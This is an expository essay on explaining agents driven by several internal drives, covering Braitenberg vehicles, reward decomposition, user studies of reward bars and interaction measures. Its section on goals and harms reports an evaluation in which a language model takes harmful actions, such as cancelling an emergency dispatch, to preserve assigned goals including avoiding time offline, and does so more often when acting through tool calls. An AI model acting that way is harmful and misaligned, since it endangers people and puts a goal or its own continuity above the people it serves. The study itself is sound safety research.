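# Explaining agents driven by several interacting internal mechanisms

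## Single mechanisms, combined drives and what an explanation must do

A mechanistic explanation of an agent's behaviour identifies the parts inside the agent and traces how they turn its inputs into actions. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a computer program that learned its behaviour from data. A *mechanism* here is a part of a system, or an organised set of parts, that turns given inputs into a given effect. Behaviour produced by a single mechanism is often easy to explain, but most interesting agents have several at once, and much of the difficulty then lies in explaining how the mechanisms combine.

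The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg gave the subject its standard toy examples in *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984), a short book of thought experiments about small carts with sensors, motors and wires between them. His Vehicle 1 has one sensor and one motor. The more the sensor detects of some quantity, such as heat, the faster the motor runs. The cart therefore moves quickly through warm places and slows down in cold ones, and because friction keeps pushing it off a straight line, its path looks erratic. An observer who hadn't seen the wire might well say that the cart was restless and preferred the cold.

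Vehicle 2 has a sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each rear wheel. Each motor's speed is proportional to the reading of the sensor that feeds it. The cart steers only by differences in wheel speed, turning towards the side of the slower wheel. In Vehicle 2a, each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the left wheel runs faster, and the cart turns right, away from the lamp, slowing down as the light fades. Vehicle 2b has the same parts, but each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side. The same lamp speeds up the right wheel, so the cart turns left, its sensor readings rise, and it hits the lamp at full speed. Braitenberg remarked that an observer would call 2a a coward and 2b aggressive.

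Let L and R be the left and right sensor readings and k the strength of the wires, with a turn to the left counted as positive. The rate of turn is then proportional to k(R − L) in 2a and to k(L − R) in 2b, while the forward speed of both is k(L + R)/2. In the same position and facing the same way, the coward (2a) and the aggressor (2b) therefore travel equally fast and turn at the same rate in opposite directions.

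Braitenberg next let some wires inhibit, so that a stronger reading slows the motor. Shaikh and Rañó (2020), in *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience*, work through all four wirings wheel by wheel, with these results:

| Wiring | Turns | Speed near the source | Braitenberg's vehicle and nickname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, excitatory | away | fast | 2a, coward |
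| Crossed, excitatory | towards | fast, until it collides | 2b, aggressive |
| Same side, inhibitory | towards | slow, until it stops facing the source | 3a, love |
| Crossed, inhibitory | away | slow, then faster as it leaves | 3b, explorer |

Because 2b and 3a both turn towards the source, an observer cannot tell how they are wired from the direction of the turn alone and has to watch the speed as well.

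### From wires to likes and dislikes

Vehicle 3c carries four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter, each pair with its own wiring to the same two motors. Each pair with its wires is a *drive*: a mechanism that pushes behaviour towards or away from some outcome, with no implication that anything feels the push. If each motor simply adds up the signals that reach it, the rate of turn to the left is proportional to

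a·(light) − b·(heat) − c·(oxygen) + d·(organic matter),

where each bracket holds the left reading minus the right one, and a to d are the strengths of the wires. Light and organic matter pull the cart round towards them. Heat and oxygen push it away, though the oxygen wires also slow it down wherever oxygen is plentiful, so that it spends a good deal of time there all the same.

An observer who cannot see the wires sees a machine that leaves hot places, charges at light bulbs and smashes them, stays where there is oxygen and organic matter, and moves on when either runs low. The observer describes each of these regularities as something the machine likes or dislikes. Because the machine also settles conflicts consistently, such as between a lamp and a heater, it seems to rank its likes. Braitenberg had his observer admit at this point that the vehicle has values and even knowledge, although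 it was built with only eight sensors and some wire.

Such a description does little to narrow down the wiring. *New Perspectives on Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides (Ferworn, 2017), describes a vehicle that rams lamps and avoids heat, but lists excitatory wires that run uncrossed from the light sensors and crossed from the temperature sensors. By the table above, that wiring would produce the opposite behaviour. The mistake is easy to miss because a description of likes and dislikes seems equally plausible beside either diagram.

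### Why building is easier than inferring

Braitenberg summed up the matter as the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". Shalizi, in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a 1997 review of Braitenberg's book, takes this to mean that designing a mechanism from scratch to do something is easier than working out how nature does it.

One reason is that several machines can produce the same behaviour. According to *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, a set of robotics course notes from 2001, this means nobody can infer a mechanism from behaviour alone. An ordinary lamp, for example, both pulls and pushes Vehicle 3c because it gives off heat as well as light. Suppose the vehicle veers towards the lamp at a rate of 2, in arbitrary units. A pull of 5 against a push of 3 would produce that rate, but so would a pull of 2.5 against a push of 0.5. Nobody could tell the two apart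 just by watching the vehicle near that kind of lamp.

Observers also tend to attribute too much of an agent's complexity to its internal mechanisms. "When we analyze a mechanism, we tend to overestimate its complexity," Braitenberg wrote, in a passage that *From Bricks To Brains* (Dawson, 2010) illustrates with a tangled pen line drawn by a robot. A drawing program written to reproduce the line would contain a long list of moves and turns. But the robot was a Vehicle 2 following a light that somebody moved about, and most of the line's complexity came from the light's movement.

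A case from biology is stronger evidence, because there researchers had assumed an entire extra mechanism. Female crickets find males by their song, and researchers had typically proposed one mechanism to locate the song and another, running in parallel, to recognise it. Dawson describes a robot that Barbara Webb and her colleagues built only to locate sounds, using four simulated nerve cells, two for hearing and two for turning. It tracked songs poorly when they altered the interval between syllables, and it picked one song when several played at once. Such behaviour had seemed to require a separate recogniser, but in the robot it was a by-product of the four cells' timing properties. Crickets may work differently, but the robot shows that much of the evidence for two mechanisms was equally good evidence for one.

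The law has limits: inventing a mechanism is easy if any behaviour will do, but harder if the aim is a particular behaviour. One of Dawson's students built two Vehicle 2s and mounted a light on one so that the other would follow it in convoy. It never did, whatever lamps she tried, although the two interacted in complicated ways that she had not intended. Knowing the wiring doesn't make the behaviour obvious either. In Vehicle 4, the motor speeds up with the stimulus only to a point and then slows again. This is a small change to the design, but Braitenberg warned his readers that they would struggle to imagine the variety of behaviour that follows. The 2001 notes distinguish the neuroscientist's problem from the engineer's, which is that even with the full program or wiring diagram, it can be hard to explain how the mechanism produces the observed behaviour.

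The makers of trained neural networks face some of both problems. Researchers can read every connection strength in such a network, as Braitenberg could in his carts. But an automatic training procedure chose those strengths, so researchers lack a builder's knowledge of what each part is for.

### Two meanings of "linear"

People who ask for a "linear" causal explanation may want either a chain or a sum. In a chain, each step causes the next: the lamp raises the sensor's reading, the reading speeds up the wheel, and the wheel turns the cart. In a sum, each cause contributes its own share. This requires the mechanisms to be *additive*, meaning that their joint effect, on a stated scale, equals the sum of their separate effects. The scale matters because when a motor is near its top speed, its response to two signals together is smaller than the sum of its responses to each alone.

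At any one instant Vehicle 3c satisfies both demands, with four chains that end in one sum. Other arrangements do not.

The strength of a drive can depend on an internal state. In the 1940s Grey Walter built robot "tortoises" that steered towards light and backed away from obstacles, and, according to *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI*, headed for a lit charging hutch when their batteries ran low. In a simplified tortoise, the battery level might set the strength of the pull towards light. This is *modulation*, in which one mechanism changes the strength or form of another's effect. Modulation that switches the effect fully on or off is called *gating*. Anyone can still trace the chain of causes from lamp to wheel, with the battery acting on one of the links. But the behaviour can no longer be explained as a sum of separate effects, because the size of the light's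 contribution depends on the charge. The *interaction* is the part that the separate effects leave unexplained.

Competition between drives makes the sum fail at a different point, where one action is chosen. A robot tortoise cannot move forwards and backwards at once, so if the stronger drive controls the wheels, strengthening the weaker one has no effect until it becomes the stronger, and then the tortoise reverses direction. The scores used to make the choice may still be additive. A causal chain can also still explain the behaviour if the drives are compared only once, but if they keep suppressing each other, the chain has no first step.

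Or suppose that either of two wires is enough to run a motor. Cutting one wire has no effect, but cutting both stops the cart. If we measure contributions by removal, each wire contributes nothing alone and the two together contribute the whole effect. A causal chain still runs through each wire, but we can no longer infer that without one step the next would not have happened. Drives that share a part raise a different problem. Their effects can still add, each along its own chain, but cutting the shared part alters both, and that part can't be assigned to one drive.

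Feedback turns the chain of causes into a loop. When the cart turns, its sensors receive new input, which alters the next turn. An arrangement in which an agent's actions change its own later inputs or internal states is a *closed loop*, and even Vehicle 2 is one. Dating the steps turns the loop back into a chain (the reading now causes the turn now, which causes the reading a moment later), but each link is then a state of the cart and its surroundings together. This is why some researchers study the vehicles as dynamical systems. The four pushes on Vehicle 3c add at every instant, but because of feedback, its path over any stretch of time is not the sum of the paths of four carts with one drive each. Those carts would have gone to different places and sensed different lamps.

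### Three tests of an explanation

An explanation should predict what the agent will do in new situations. The two accounts of the cart by the hot lamp agree about that lamp, but for a lamp that gives the same light and no heat, one predicts a turn of 5 and the other a turn of 2.5. The long drawing program reproduces one pen line but can't predict the line when the light takes another route. The label "coward" does better, because Vehicle 2a usually does leave the light. But it gives the wrong prediction when the lamp is dead ahead, because both sensors then read the same and the vehicle drives straight into the lamp.

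An explanation should also predict what happens when someone changes the agent's internal parts, for example by cutting the heat wires or swapping left and right. We can work this out from the wiring diagram, but not from the word "coward". This test matters because machines with different mechanisms can behave identically on every ordinary input. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what actually produces the behaviour, not just the behaviour, and interventions are the main way to check this. They can mislead when two wires do the same job, because cutting only one has no effect and that wire then seems to do nothing.

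A person should also be able to follow the explanation. A complete list of the connection strengths in a large language model passes the other two tests, at least in principle, since anyone with enough computing power can run the model, altered or unaltered, and see what it does. But the list is useless to a human reader as an explanation. Cutting detail to help that reader usually makes the explanation less accurate on the other tests, and how much accuracy it can lose depends on what it is for.

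### Parts and tools

Experiments on artificial agents use a few terms, most of which have a counterpart in the carts. A *neuron* in an artificial network is a unit that multiplies each number it receives by a connection strength (a *weight*), adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. The output is the neuron's *activation*.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, which components in each layer read and add their results to. Researchers call these shared activations the *residual stream*. An *attention head* is a component that moves information between tokens. At each position, it assigns weights to the earlier positions and copies over a weighted mixture of their information. At the end, the model converts the stream into *logits*, one score for each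 possible next token, and turns these scores into probabilities. The *logit margin* is the difference between the logits of two options. With only two options, a margin of 0 means even odds, and a margin of 2 means the higher-scoring option has a probability of about 88 per cent. A *circuit* is a set of components that together produce a given behaviour, as the light sensors, their wires and the motors do in a cart.

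The simplest intervention is *ablation*, in which researchers remove or neutralise a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and see what changes. In a cart, this would mean cutting a wire. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two inputs and, during one run, replace a component's value with its value from the other. With a cart, this would mean recording a sensor's reading beside a lamp and feeding it to the motor in the dark. If the cart then turns as though the lamp were there, that reading is enough to cause the turn. A *steering vector* is a direction in activation space that researchers add to the model's internal state to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, much as a small constant voltage on one wire would bias a cart to one side. Researchers often compute it by taking the average activations on texts that show the behaviour and subtracting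 the average on texts that do not.

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error from *reward*, a number they receive after acting. Many estimate a *Q-value* for each available action, which is the total reward they can expect if they take that action now and then follow their policy (their rule for choosing actions). Later rewards usually count for less in this total. In the simplest design, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The agent uses rewards to learn its Q-values, but once trained, it can keep choosing actions by those values long after the rewards have stopped.

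## Drives whose effects add up

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described a body that one force pushes north while another pushes it east. It ends up where it would have gone if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill used the term *composition of causes* for cases like this, where the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. He contrasted them with chemistry, where adding the properties of hydrogen to those of oxygen does not give the properties of water.

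Causes whose effects add up can also cancel out. In another of Mill's examples, a stream fills a reservoir while a drain empties it. If water enters and leaves at the same rate, the level stays constant even though the stream and the drain are both acting. Likewise, if light pulls a cart to the left and heat pushes it equally hard to the right, the cart drives straight, and an observer could easily conclude that it had neither drive.

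The philosopher William Wimsatt later gave four conditions for a property of a whole to be a mere aggregate of the properties of its parts. The property must stay the same when parts are rearranged or swapped for equivalent ones. Adding or removing parts must change it only in amount. It must stay the same after the whole is taken apart and put back together. Finally, the parts must not interact in ways that strengthen or weaken their contributions to the property. The weight of a heap of stones meets all four conditions. Volume often fails the last one. For example, mixing a litre of alcohol with a litre of water makes less than two litres.

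Whether the rate at which Braitenberg's carts turn is an aggregate of their parts depends on what we count as a part. Vehicles 2a and 2b contain the same sensors, motors and wires but turn in opposite directions, so the rate of turn is not an aggregate of those components. In Vehicle 3c, however, we can take the wiring as given and count the four signals that reach the motors as the parts. The rate of turn is then their sum. When drives add up like this, the agent is about as easy to explain as it can be, because measuring each drive once on its own is enough to predict every combination.

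### Adding on which scale

Two drives whose effects add in logits can seem to reinforce each other in probabilities. Suppose a language model has a logit margin of −4 for some option, which gives the option a probability of 0.018, and two drives each add 2 to the margin. Either drive alone raises the probability to 0.119, a gain of about 0.10. Both together raise it to 0.5, a gain of about 0.48, which is more than twice the sum of the separate gains.

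Starting the model elsewhere changes the apparent relationship between the same two drives:

| Starting margin | Neither drive | One drive | Both drives | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.202 | 0.482 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.762 | 0.482 |

The drives seem to cooperate when the starting margin is −4, to act independently when it is −2, and to interfere with each other when it is 0. The drives are the same in every row. The curve that converts margins into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same push changes the probability a lot near the middle and hardly at all near the ends.

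A claim that two drives interact means little unless it specifies the scale on which their effects are measured. The best scale is usually the one on which the mechanism adds the effects. A transformer adds them in the residual stream, and logits are closer to that stream than probabilities are, although the model rescales the stream before computing logits. If effects multiply, for example when one drive doubles a speed and another triples it, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

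Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of values. For example, if a drive makes an action more likely when the battery is low and less likely when it is full, no such change will make the drive's effect constant. A researcher who tries five scales and reports the one on which the effects happen to add has weaker evidence than one who chose the scale beforehand, based on what is known about the mechanism.

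### Splitting a reward into parts

In reinforcement learning, designers can guarantee an exact sum. They often write the reward as several terms anyway, such as points for damaging an enemy and a penalty for damaging an ally, but the learning algorithm normally receives only the total. In *reward decomposition* it receives the separate terms as well. If R_c(s, a) is the reward of type c for taking action a in state s, then

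R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a),

where the sum runs over all the types. Since a Q-value is an expected total, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, the Q-values split in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where Q_c(s, a) is the part of the Q-value that comes from rewards of type c. Researchers usually draw these values as a row of bars for each action.

Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, tested the idea on an agent that collects fruit on a grid while lightning strikes at random. The agent had nine reward types, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. To explain why it moved right and not up, they subtracted each reward type's bar for "up" from its bar for "right". Four types favoured up, by 0.20 in total. The three largest differences favouring right added up to 0.22, enough to outweigh those four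 without the rest. In most of their comparisons, a single reward type was enough.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues turned this shortcut into a fuller definition of a *minimal sufficient explanation*. For example, a delivery robot might prefer the left corridor to the right one when the differences between the bars are +6 for punctuality, +3 for battery, +1 for smooth driving, −7 for collisions and −1 for noise. The disadvantages of going left total 8. Punctuality and battery form the positive half of the explanation because they are the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the disadvantages, with a total of 9.

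The negative half shows why both advantages are necessary. Without the smaller one, the advantages would total only 6, so we look for the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds 6. Collisions alone exceed it. The robot therefore goes left because the savings in time and battery outweigh the greater risk of a collision, and the explanation can leave out smoothness and noise. If an action is better in every respect, both halves are empty.

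The explanation always concerns two particular actions. Erwig and colleagues point out that showing that an action beats every alternative can take a much longer list, because the action may beat different alternatives for unrelated reasons.

Even a simple breakdown by reward type can reveal things that a single Q-value hides. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated rocket. Near the landing pad, almost all of the agent's preference came from *shaping rewards*, extra terms that designers add to guide learning, in this case for low speed and closeness to the pad. The penalty for crashing hardly mattered. In another agent, reward types that could only bring penalties had large positive predicted values, an error that the total alone would probably not have revealed. The team traced it to small early errors by the training algorithm, which later updates amplified.

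The equations hold for any split whose parts sum to the total, but a decomposition explains something only if the reader understands its labels. So far, that has mostly depended on the designer. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that instead uses a language model to rewrite the code of an existing reward function as separate, named components.

### What each bar depends on

Each Q_c depends on all the drives, although the sum doesn't show this. Q_c measures only one type of reward, but the amount the agent will collect depends on its actual policy, which all the drives shape together.

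A robot stands at the door of a building with two rooms. The left room is worth +10 for food and −6 for heat, a total of 4. The right room is worth +3 for food and 0 for heat, a total of 3. The robot will turn left once inside, so its bars for "enter" are food +10 and heat −6. If a designer doubles the penalty for heat and retrains the robot, the left room's total falls to −2 and the robot will turn right. The bars for "enter" become food +3 and heat 0. The food bar has fallen by 7 although the reward for food is unchanged, and the heat bar has disappeared because the penalty for heat grew. Anyone who compared the two robots by their bars would wrongly conclude that the second has no aversion to heat.

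The bars add up exactly for one agent with one policy, but they are not the separate effects of its drives in Mill's sense. They explain the robot's choice at the door, but predicting what it would do if someone weakened a drive and retrained it requires either a new training run or a model of the whole environment. A large bar also does not necessarily mean a large reward. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes a Pacman agent trained with a reward of 1 point for an ordinary pill and 20 or more for a ghost. The agent concentrated on the pills because the maze is full of them.

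The training method also determines what a bar means. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three methods:

| Method | What each component assumes about later actions |
|---|---|
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | the agent will pursue this reward type alone |
| Decomposed SARSA | the agent will keep exploring, with some random actions |
| Decomposed Q-learning (drQ) | the agent will take the action with the highest total |

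In a small grid world, the HRA agent reached the cell just below a treasure and then drove into the wall until time ran out. Moving up would have brought the treasure and ended the run. But the gold component's value for hitting the wall included gold the agent could still fetch afterwards, and the treasure component's value included the treasure it could still fetch. Added together, these values made hitting the wall look better than moving up at every step. The agent did choose its moves by these values, but they did not predict the rewards it would get.

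With drQ, each component learns from the action that is best overall. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that its components converge to the correct values when the agent can store a separate value for every state and action. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, although in the grid world the learned values were very close to the true ones. Decomposed SARSA did about as well there. Its bars describe an agent that still occasionally acts at random, and this weakness showed up outside the grid world.

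### What people learn from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, attacking one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The agent had learned from six types of reward, one for damaging and one for destroying each of three kinds of target (enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities). One group saw only the game, a second also saw reward bars, a third saw the game with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values, and a fourth saw all three.

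At each decision, participants predicted the attack, then saw what the agent did and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw only the game. Across all groups, participants with reward bars did significantly better than those without (p = .012), while the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = .086).

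Participants' accuracy in predicting the agent's choices varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. At three decision points, the group that saw both kinds of explanation did worst and the group with no explanation did best. One participant with no explanation predicted correctly by assuming that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some who had seen both kinds tried to weigh every factor at once. At another decision point, everyone in the group with only reward bars guessed wrong, because the choice depended on the agent's own health, which the saliency maps could reveal but the bars could not. An explanation can evidently help people describe an agent's drives without helping them predict what those drives will lead it to do in a particular case.

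The reward bars also showed a strongly negative component for damage to friends, even for many attacks on enemies. This suggested that the agent expected to attack its allies later, although it never seemed to attack a friendly unit unless it had no alternative. Only eight people noticed this, all of whom had access to the reward bars. The negative values came from training with decomposed SARSA. During training, the agent sometimes attacked allies at random, and its values included the future cost of those attacks. The random attacks stopped after training, but the values didn't change. The bars therefore accurately showed the values the agent used to choose its actions, but were misleading about what it would do later.

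Later studies gave people a task better suited to the bars. Septon and colleagues had 127 people judge which of two rewards a simulated driver prioritised, and 159 people do the same for Pacman agents. Some saw reward bars and others saw short videos. The bars improved judgements in both settings. For a driver that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with only videos were right 18 or 26 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers picked the scenes. With bars, the figures were 44 and 55 per cent.

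Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, which complicates how to interpret their reward bars. They describe the bars as reflecting the agent's true decision-making, and the bars do reflect how the agent chose its actions. But given what Juozapaitis and colleagues found, the bars may not have matched the rewards that followed. The study supports using reward bars to convey an agent's priorities, but leaves open how well they convey what rewards to expect.

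Showing the consequences of actions alongside the bars helps further. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) made videos comparing what a simulated car did with what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then followed its usual policy for a few steps. Among 115 participants, those who saw these videos together with reward bars correctly identified 64 per cent of the agent's priorities. The figure was 45 per cent for bars alone, 42 per cent for the comparison videos alone, and 31 per cent for ordinary summary videos. A plausible reason is that the comparison videos show part of the policy that every bar depends on.

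In a second study 49 people tried all three explanations, and the combination again did best, at 63 per cent. The researchers always showed it last, so practice may have helped, but that cannot explain the first study's result, because each person there saw only one kind. Yet 26 of the 49 ranked the combination as their least favourite, and confidence did not differ significantly between the explanations. Asking people which explanation they like, or how sure they feel, is therefore a poor way to find out which one works.

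*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that combine reward decomposition with another method, including those by Anderson and colleagues and by Amitai and colleagues. In an earlier survey of the same name (2022), Milani, Topin and colleagues argue that bars are not enough, because someone who sees that a component is wrong still does not know how to correct it. They suggest tracing each component back to the training experiences that produced it. For the agent that expected to harm its allies, such a trace would presumably have led to the random attacks.

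### Goals and harms in a language model

A language model doesn't receive a reward split into labelled parts when it acts, so finding out whether its drives add up takes an experiment. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested this on one older open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each prompt gave the model a goal that it could preserve only by doing harm. The 14 goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The 18 harms ranged from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing every goal with every harm produced 252 conflicts.

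In the simplest version, the model answered with one of two letters, one for doing the harm and the other for refusing and losing the goal. Jaipersaud and Creager measured the difference between the two letters' logits and averaged it over ten variants of each prompt to cancel out the effects of wording and option order.

They measured the importance of the goals and the severity of the harms separately, by asking the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be worse. They then fitted a *Bradley–Terry model* to its answers, which places each item on a line so that the distance between two items gives the log-odds of judging one worse than the other. A single line for each set matched the direction of 99 per cent of the goal comparisons and 98 per cent of the harm comparisons. The model had not yet compared any goal with a harm, so the two scales could not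 have been fitted to the answers they were later used to predict.

The additive hypothesis is then

margin ≈ α + β_G·(goal importance) − β_H·(harm severity),

with three numbers to estimate: a constant and one slope for each scale. A goal should shift the margin by the same amount whatever the harm. Jaipersaud and Creager fitted this and several rival models to some of the conflicts and scored them on the others. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the withheld margins that a model accounts for:

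| Model | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | .234 |
| Harm severity only | .302 |
| Both, added | .558 |
| Both, plus an offset for each category of harm | .590 |
| Both, plus an interaction (importance × severity) | .592 |
| A separate additive effect for every goal and harm | .810 |
| The same, plus a simple interaction between them | .888 |

The additive model also held up when an entire goal (.544) or an entire harm (.557) was withheld, so it extends to items with conflicts it was not fitted on.

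The additive model of importance and severity scores .558 in the table. Letting the two interact adds only .034, while giving every goal and harm its own fixed effect adds .252 and keeps the model purely additive. Most of the variation the first model misses therefore comes from particular goals and harms that have stronger or weaker effects than their positions on the two scales suggest. Some interaction does exist, since allowing for it in the more flexible model raises the score from .810 to .888, but the effects are largely additive.

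The category offsets tested one way in which addition might fail. Some people hold *protected values*. For example, they refuse to trade a human life for any amount of money. Safety training targets whole kinds of behaviour, such as deception and coercion, so it might have given the model similar values. The small gain from the offsets is evidence against the model protecting whole categories in this way, though it could still refuse to trade off individual harms.

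The study measures a pattern in answers. It does not show that the network contains separate mechanisms for goals and harms, because a single mechanism that computed an action's overall acceptability could produce the same table. Distinguishing these possibilities would require interventions on the model's internal activations.

The choice of scale also matters. When Jaipersaud and Creager converted the margins into probabilities, 62 of the 252 conflicts had probabilities near 0 and 135 had probabilities near 1. In those conflicts, making a goal somewhat more important could shift the margin as much as in any other conflict but leave the model's choices almost unchanged. A researcher who looked only at choices could easily conclude that goals matter in some conflicts and not in others.

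### From one letter to a mailbox

A model's preference in a one-letter answer might not carry over into action. To check, Jaipersaud and Creager inserted one of the two answers into the transcript as though the model had given it, then asked the model to act by calling a software tool. The model took the harmful action about 98 per cent of the time after the harmful answer, compared with about 3 per cent after the refusal, so in this narrow setting the margin almost determines the action.

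They next placed 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios. With one-letter answers, the new margins roughly followed the line

margin in context ≈ −7.53 + 1.10 × (original margin).

Since the slope is close to 1, the scenario acted much like another additive drive, pushing every conflict towards refusal by a similar amount. The push was large enough to move an evenly balanced conflict to odds of nearly 1,900 to 1 against the harm. But the fit was loose, with a rank correlation of .69 between the old and new margins, so the scenarios also reordered many of the conflicts.

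The form of the response pulled the other way. In the same scenarios, the average probability of harm was .375 with one-letter answers. When the model described its next step in a sentence, it chose the harmful action in .478 of responses, and when it had to issue a tool call, in .738. Jaipersaud and Creager split such rates into two factors:

rate of harm = (share of responses that settle the conflict) × (share of those that are harmful).

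Moving from sentences to tool calls changed which way the model settled the conflict much more than whether it settled it. The first factor (whether) fell from .917 to .869, and the second (which way) rose from .521 to .849. Because the factors multiply, a given change in one affects the rate more when the other is high. Their effects add only on a logarithmic scale.

The last experiments put the model in a simulated mailbox, where it could act over several turns. When the prompt laid out the facts and named the harmful action as the only way to save the goal, the rate of harm was .453. It fell to .254 when the model had to infer which action would save the goal, and to .028 when it also had to find the facts by reading its mail. In 84 per cent of the runs in that last condition, the model never settled the conflict, according to the language model that classified them (one of the researchers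 checked 30 runs and agreed with 25 of its labels). Between a sixth and a fifth of the runs that did settle it ended in harm, so the .028 rate does not mean that the model almost always refused. These rates pool all 94 conflicts, so they don't show whether the effects of goals and harms still add up when the model has to discover the conflict for itself.

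## Drives that switch on or rescale one another

An animal may approach food only when it is hungry and can see the food. A researcher who tested hunger with no food in sight, and the sight of food on an animal that had just eaten, would conclude that neither affects behaviour. Testing each drive once, on its own, is enough when their effects add up, but it misses behaviour that depends on both together.

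### Putting a number on an interaction

Suppose we can switch two components of an agent on and off independently. Let v(12) be the strength of some behaviour with both components on, v(1) and v(2) its strength with only one of them on, and v(none) its strength with both off. The interaction is then

I(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none).

The last term corrects for behaviour that occurs even with both components off, which the two subtractions would otherwise remove once too often. Three toy agents show what the number means:

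| Agent | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Interaction | Shapley value of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: approaches only if hungry and food is visible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| OR: flees at the sight or the sound of a predator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Additive: each drive supplies half the speed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. To calculate it, we switch the parts on one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each part adds. In the AND agent, hunger adds 0 if it is switched on before food and 1 if it is switched on after, so its average is 0.5. In the OR agent, the sight of the predator adds 1 if it is switched on before the sound and 0 if it is switched on after, so its average is also 0.5.

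Shapley values sum to the total effect, which makes them useful for dividing credit. But they are the same for all three agents, even though the agents differ in ways that matter for intervention. Disabling one part is enough to stop the AND agent from approaching, but we have to disable both to stop the OR agent from fleeing.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case that fits the AND row. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, would write an advertisement for cleaning with either bleach or ammonia alone. It refused to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. If we count a refusal as 1, neither chemical has any effect alone and the interaction accounts for the whole refusal.

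The *Möbius formula* extends the calculation to any set S of components:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of components in S. For three components this gives

I(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(none).

I(123) is the part of the behaviour left after subtracting the baseline, the three single effects and the three pairwise interactions. Adding the terms for all the subsets of S gives v(S), so the terms contain all the information in the original measurements. Shapley values contain less information because they divide each interaction equally among its members. Each part of the AND agent gets 0 for its own effect plus half of +1, and each part of the OR agent gets 1 plus half of −1, so every part gets ½ in both agents.

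The sign of an interaction is harder to interpret when it involves more than two components. If an agent acts only when three conditions all hold, the only non-zero term is I(123) = +1. If any one of three alarms is enough to make it flee, each alarm has a single effect of +1, each pair has an interaction of −1, and the three-way term is also +1. So a positive three-way term is not evidence of a three-way AND unless we also know the pairwise terms. Measuring every combination also quickly becomes impractical, since each extra component doubles the number of combinations.

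A modulator often only rescales an effect. Suppose a fed animal approaches visible food with strength 1 and a hungry one with strength 3, and neither approaches when no food is visible. The interaction is then 3 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 2. Taking logarithms removes this kind of interaction only if every value is above zero, so it doesn't work for a gate that shuts completely.

The interaction formula is also symmetric, so it gives the same number whether hunger adjusts the response to food or food releases a response driven by hunger. Finding out which component modulates the other requires an experiment on the connections between them.

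### Removal reverses the sign

Experimenters often begin with an intact agent and take parts away. Let w be the amount of behaviour lost. In the AND agent, removing hunger loses 1, removing the sight of food loses 1, and removing both also loses 1. The interaction between the losses is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the OR agent, removing either signal loses nothing and removing both loses 1, so the interaction between the losses is +1. The signs are the opposite of those in the table, and this holds for any agent with two parts:

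w(12) − w(1) − w(2) = −I(12).

If the agent has three parts, the three-way term keeps its sign. "Synergy" and "redundancy" are therefore ambiguous until we know whether the researchers added or removed parts.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million individual cells. It analyzes *features*, patterns of activation that an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes them easier to label than neurons. Kendiukhov took eight triplets of features from four groups of biological processes, such as cell division, and ablated the features in each triplet singly, in pairs and all three together in 200 cells. The study then measured how features near the model's output changed.

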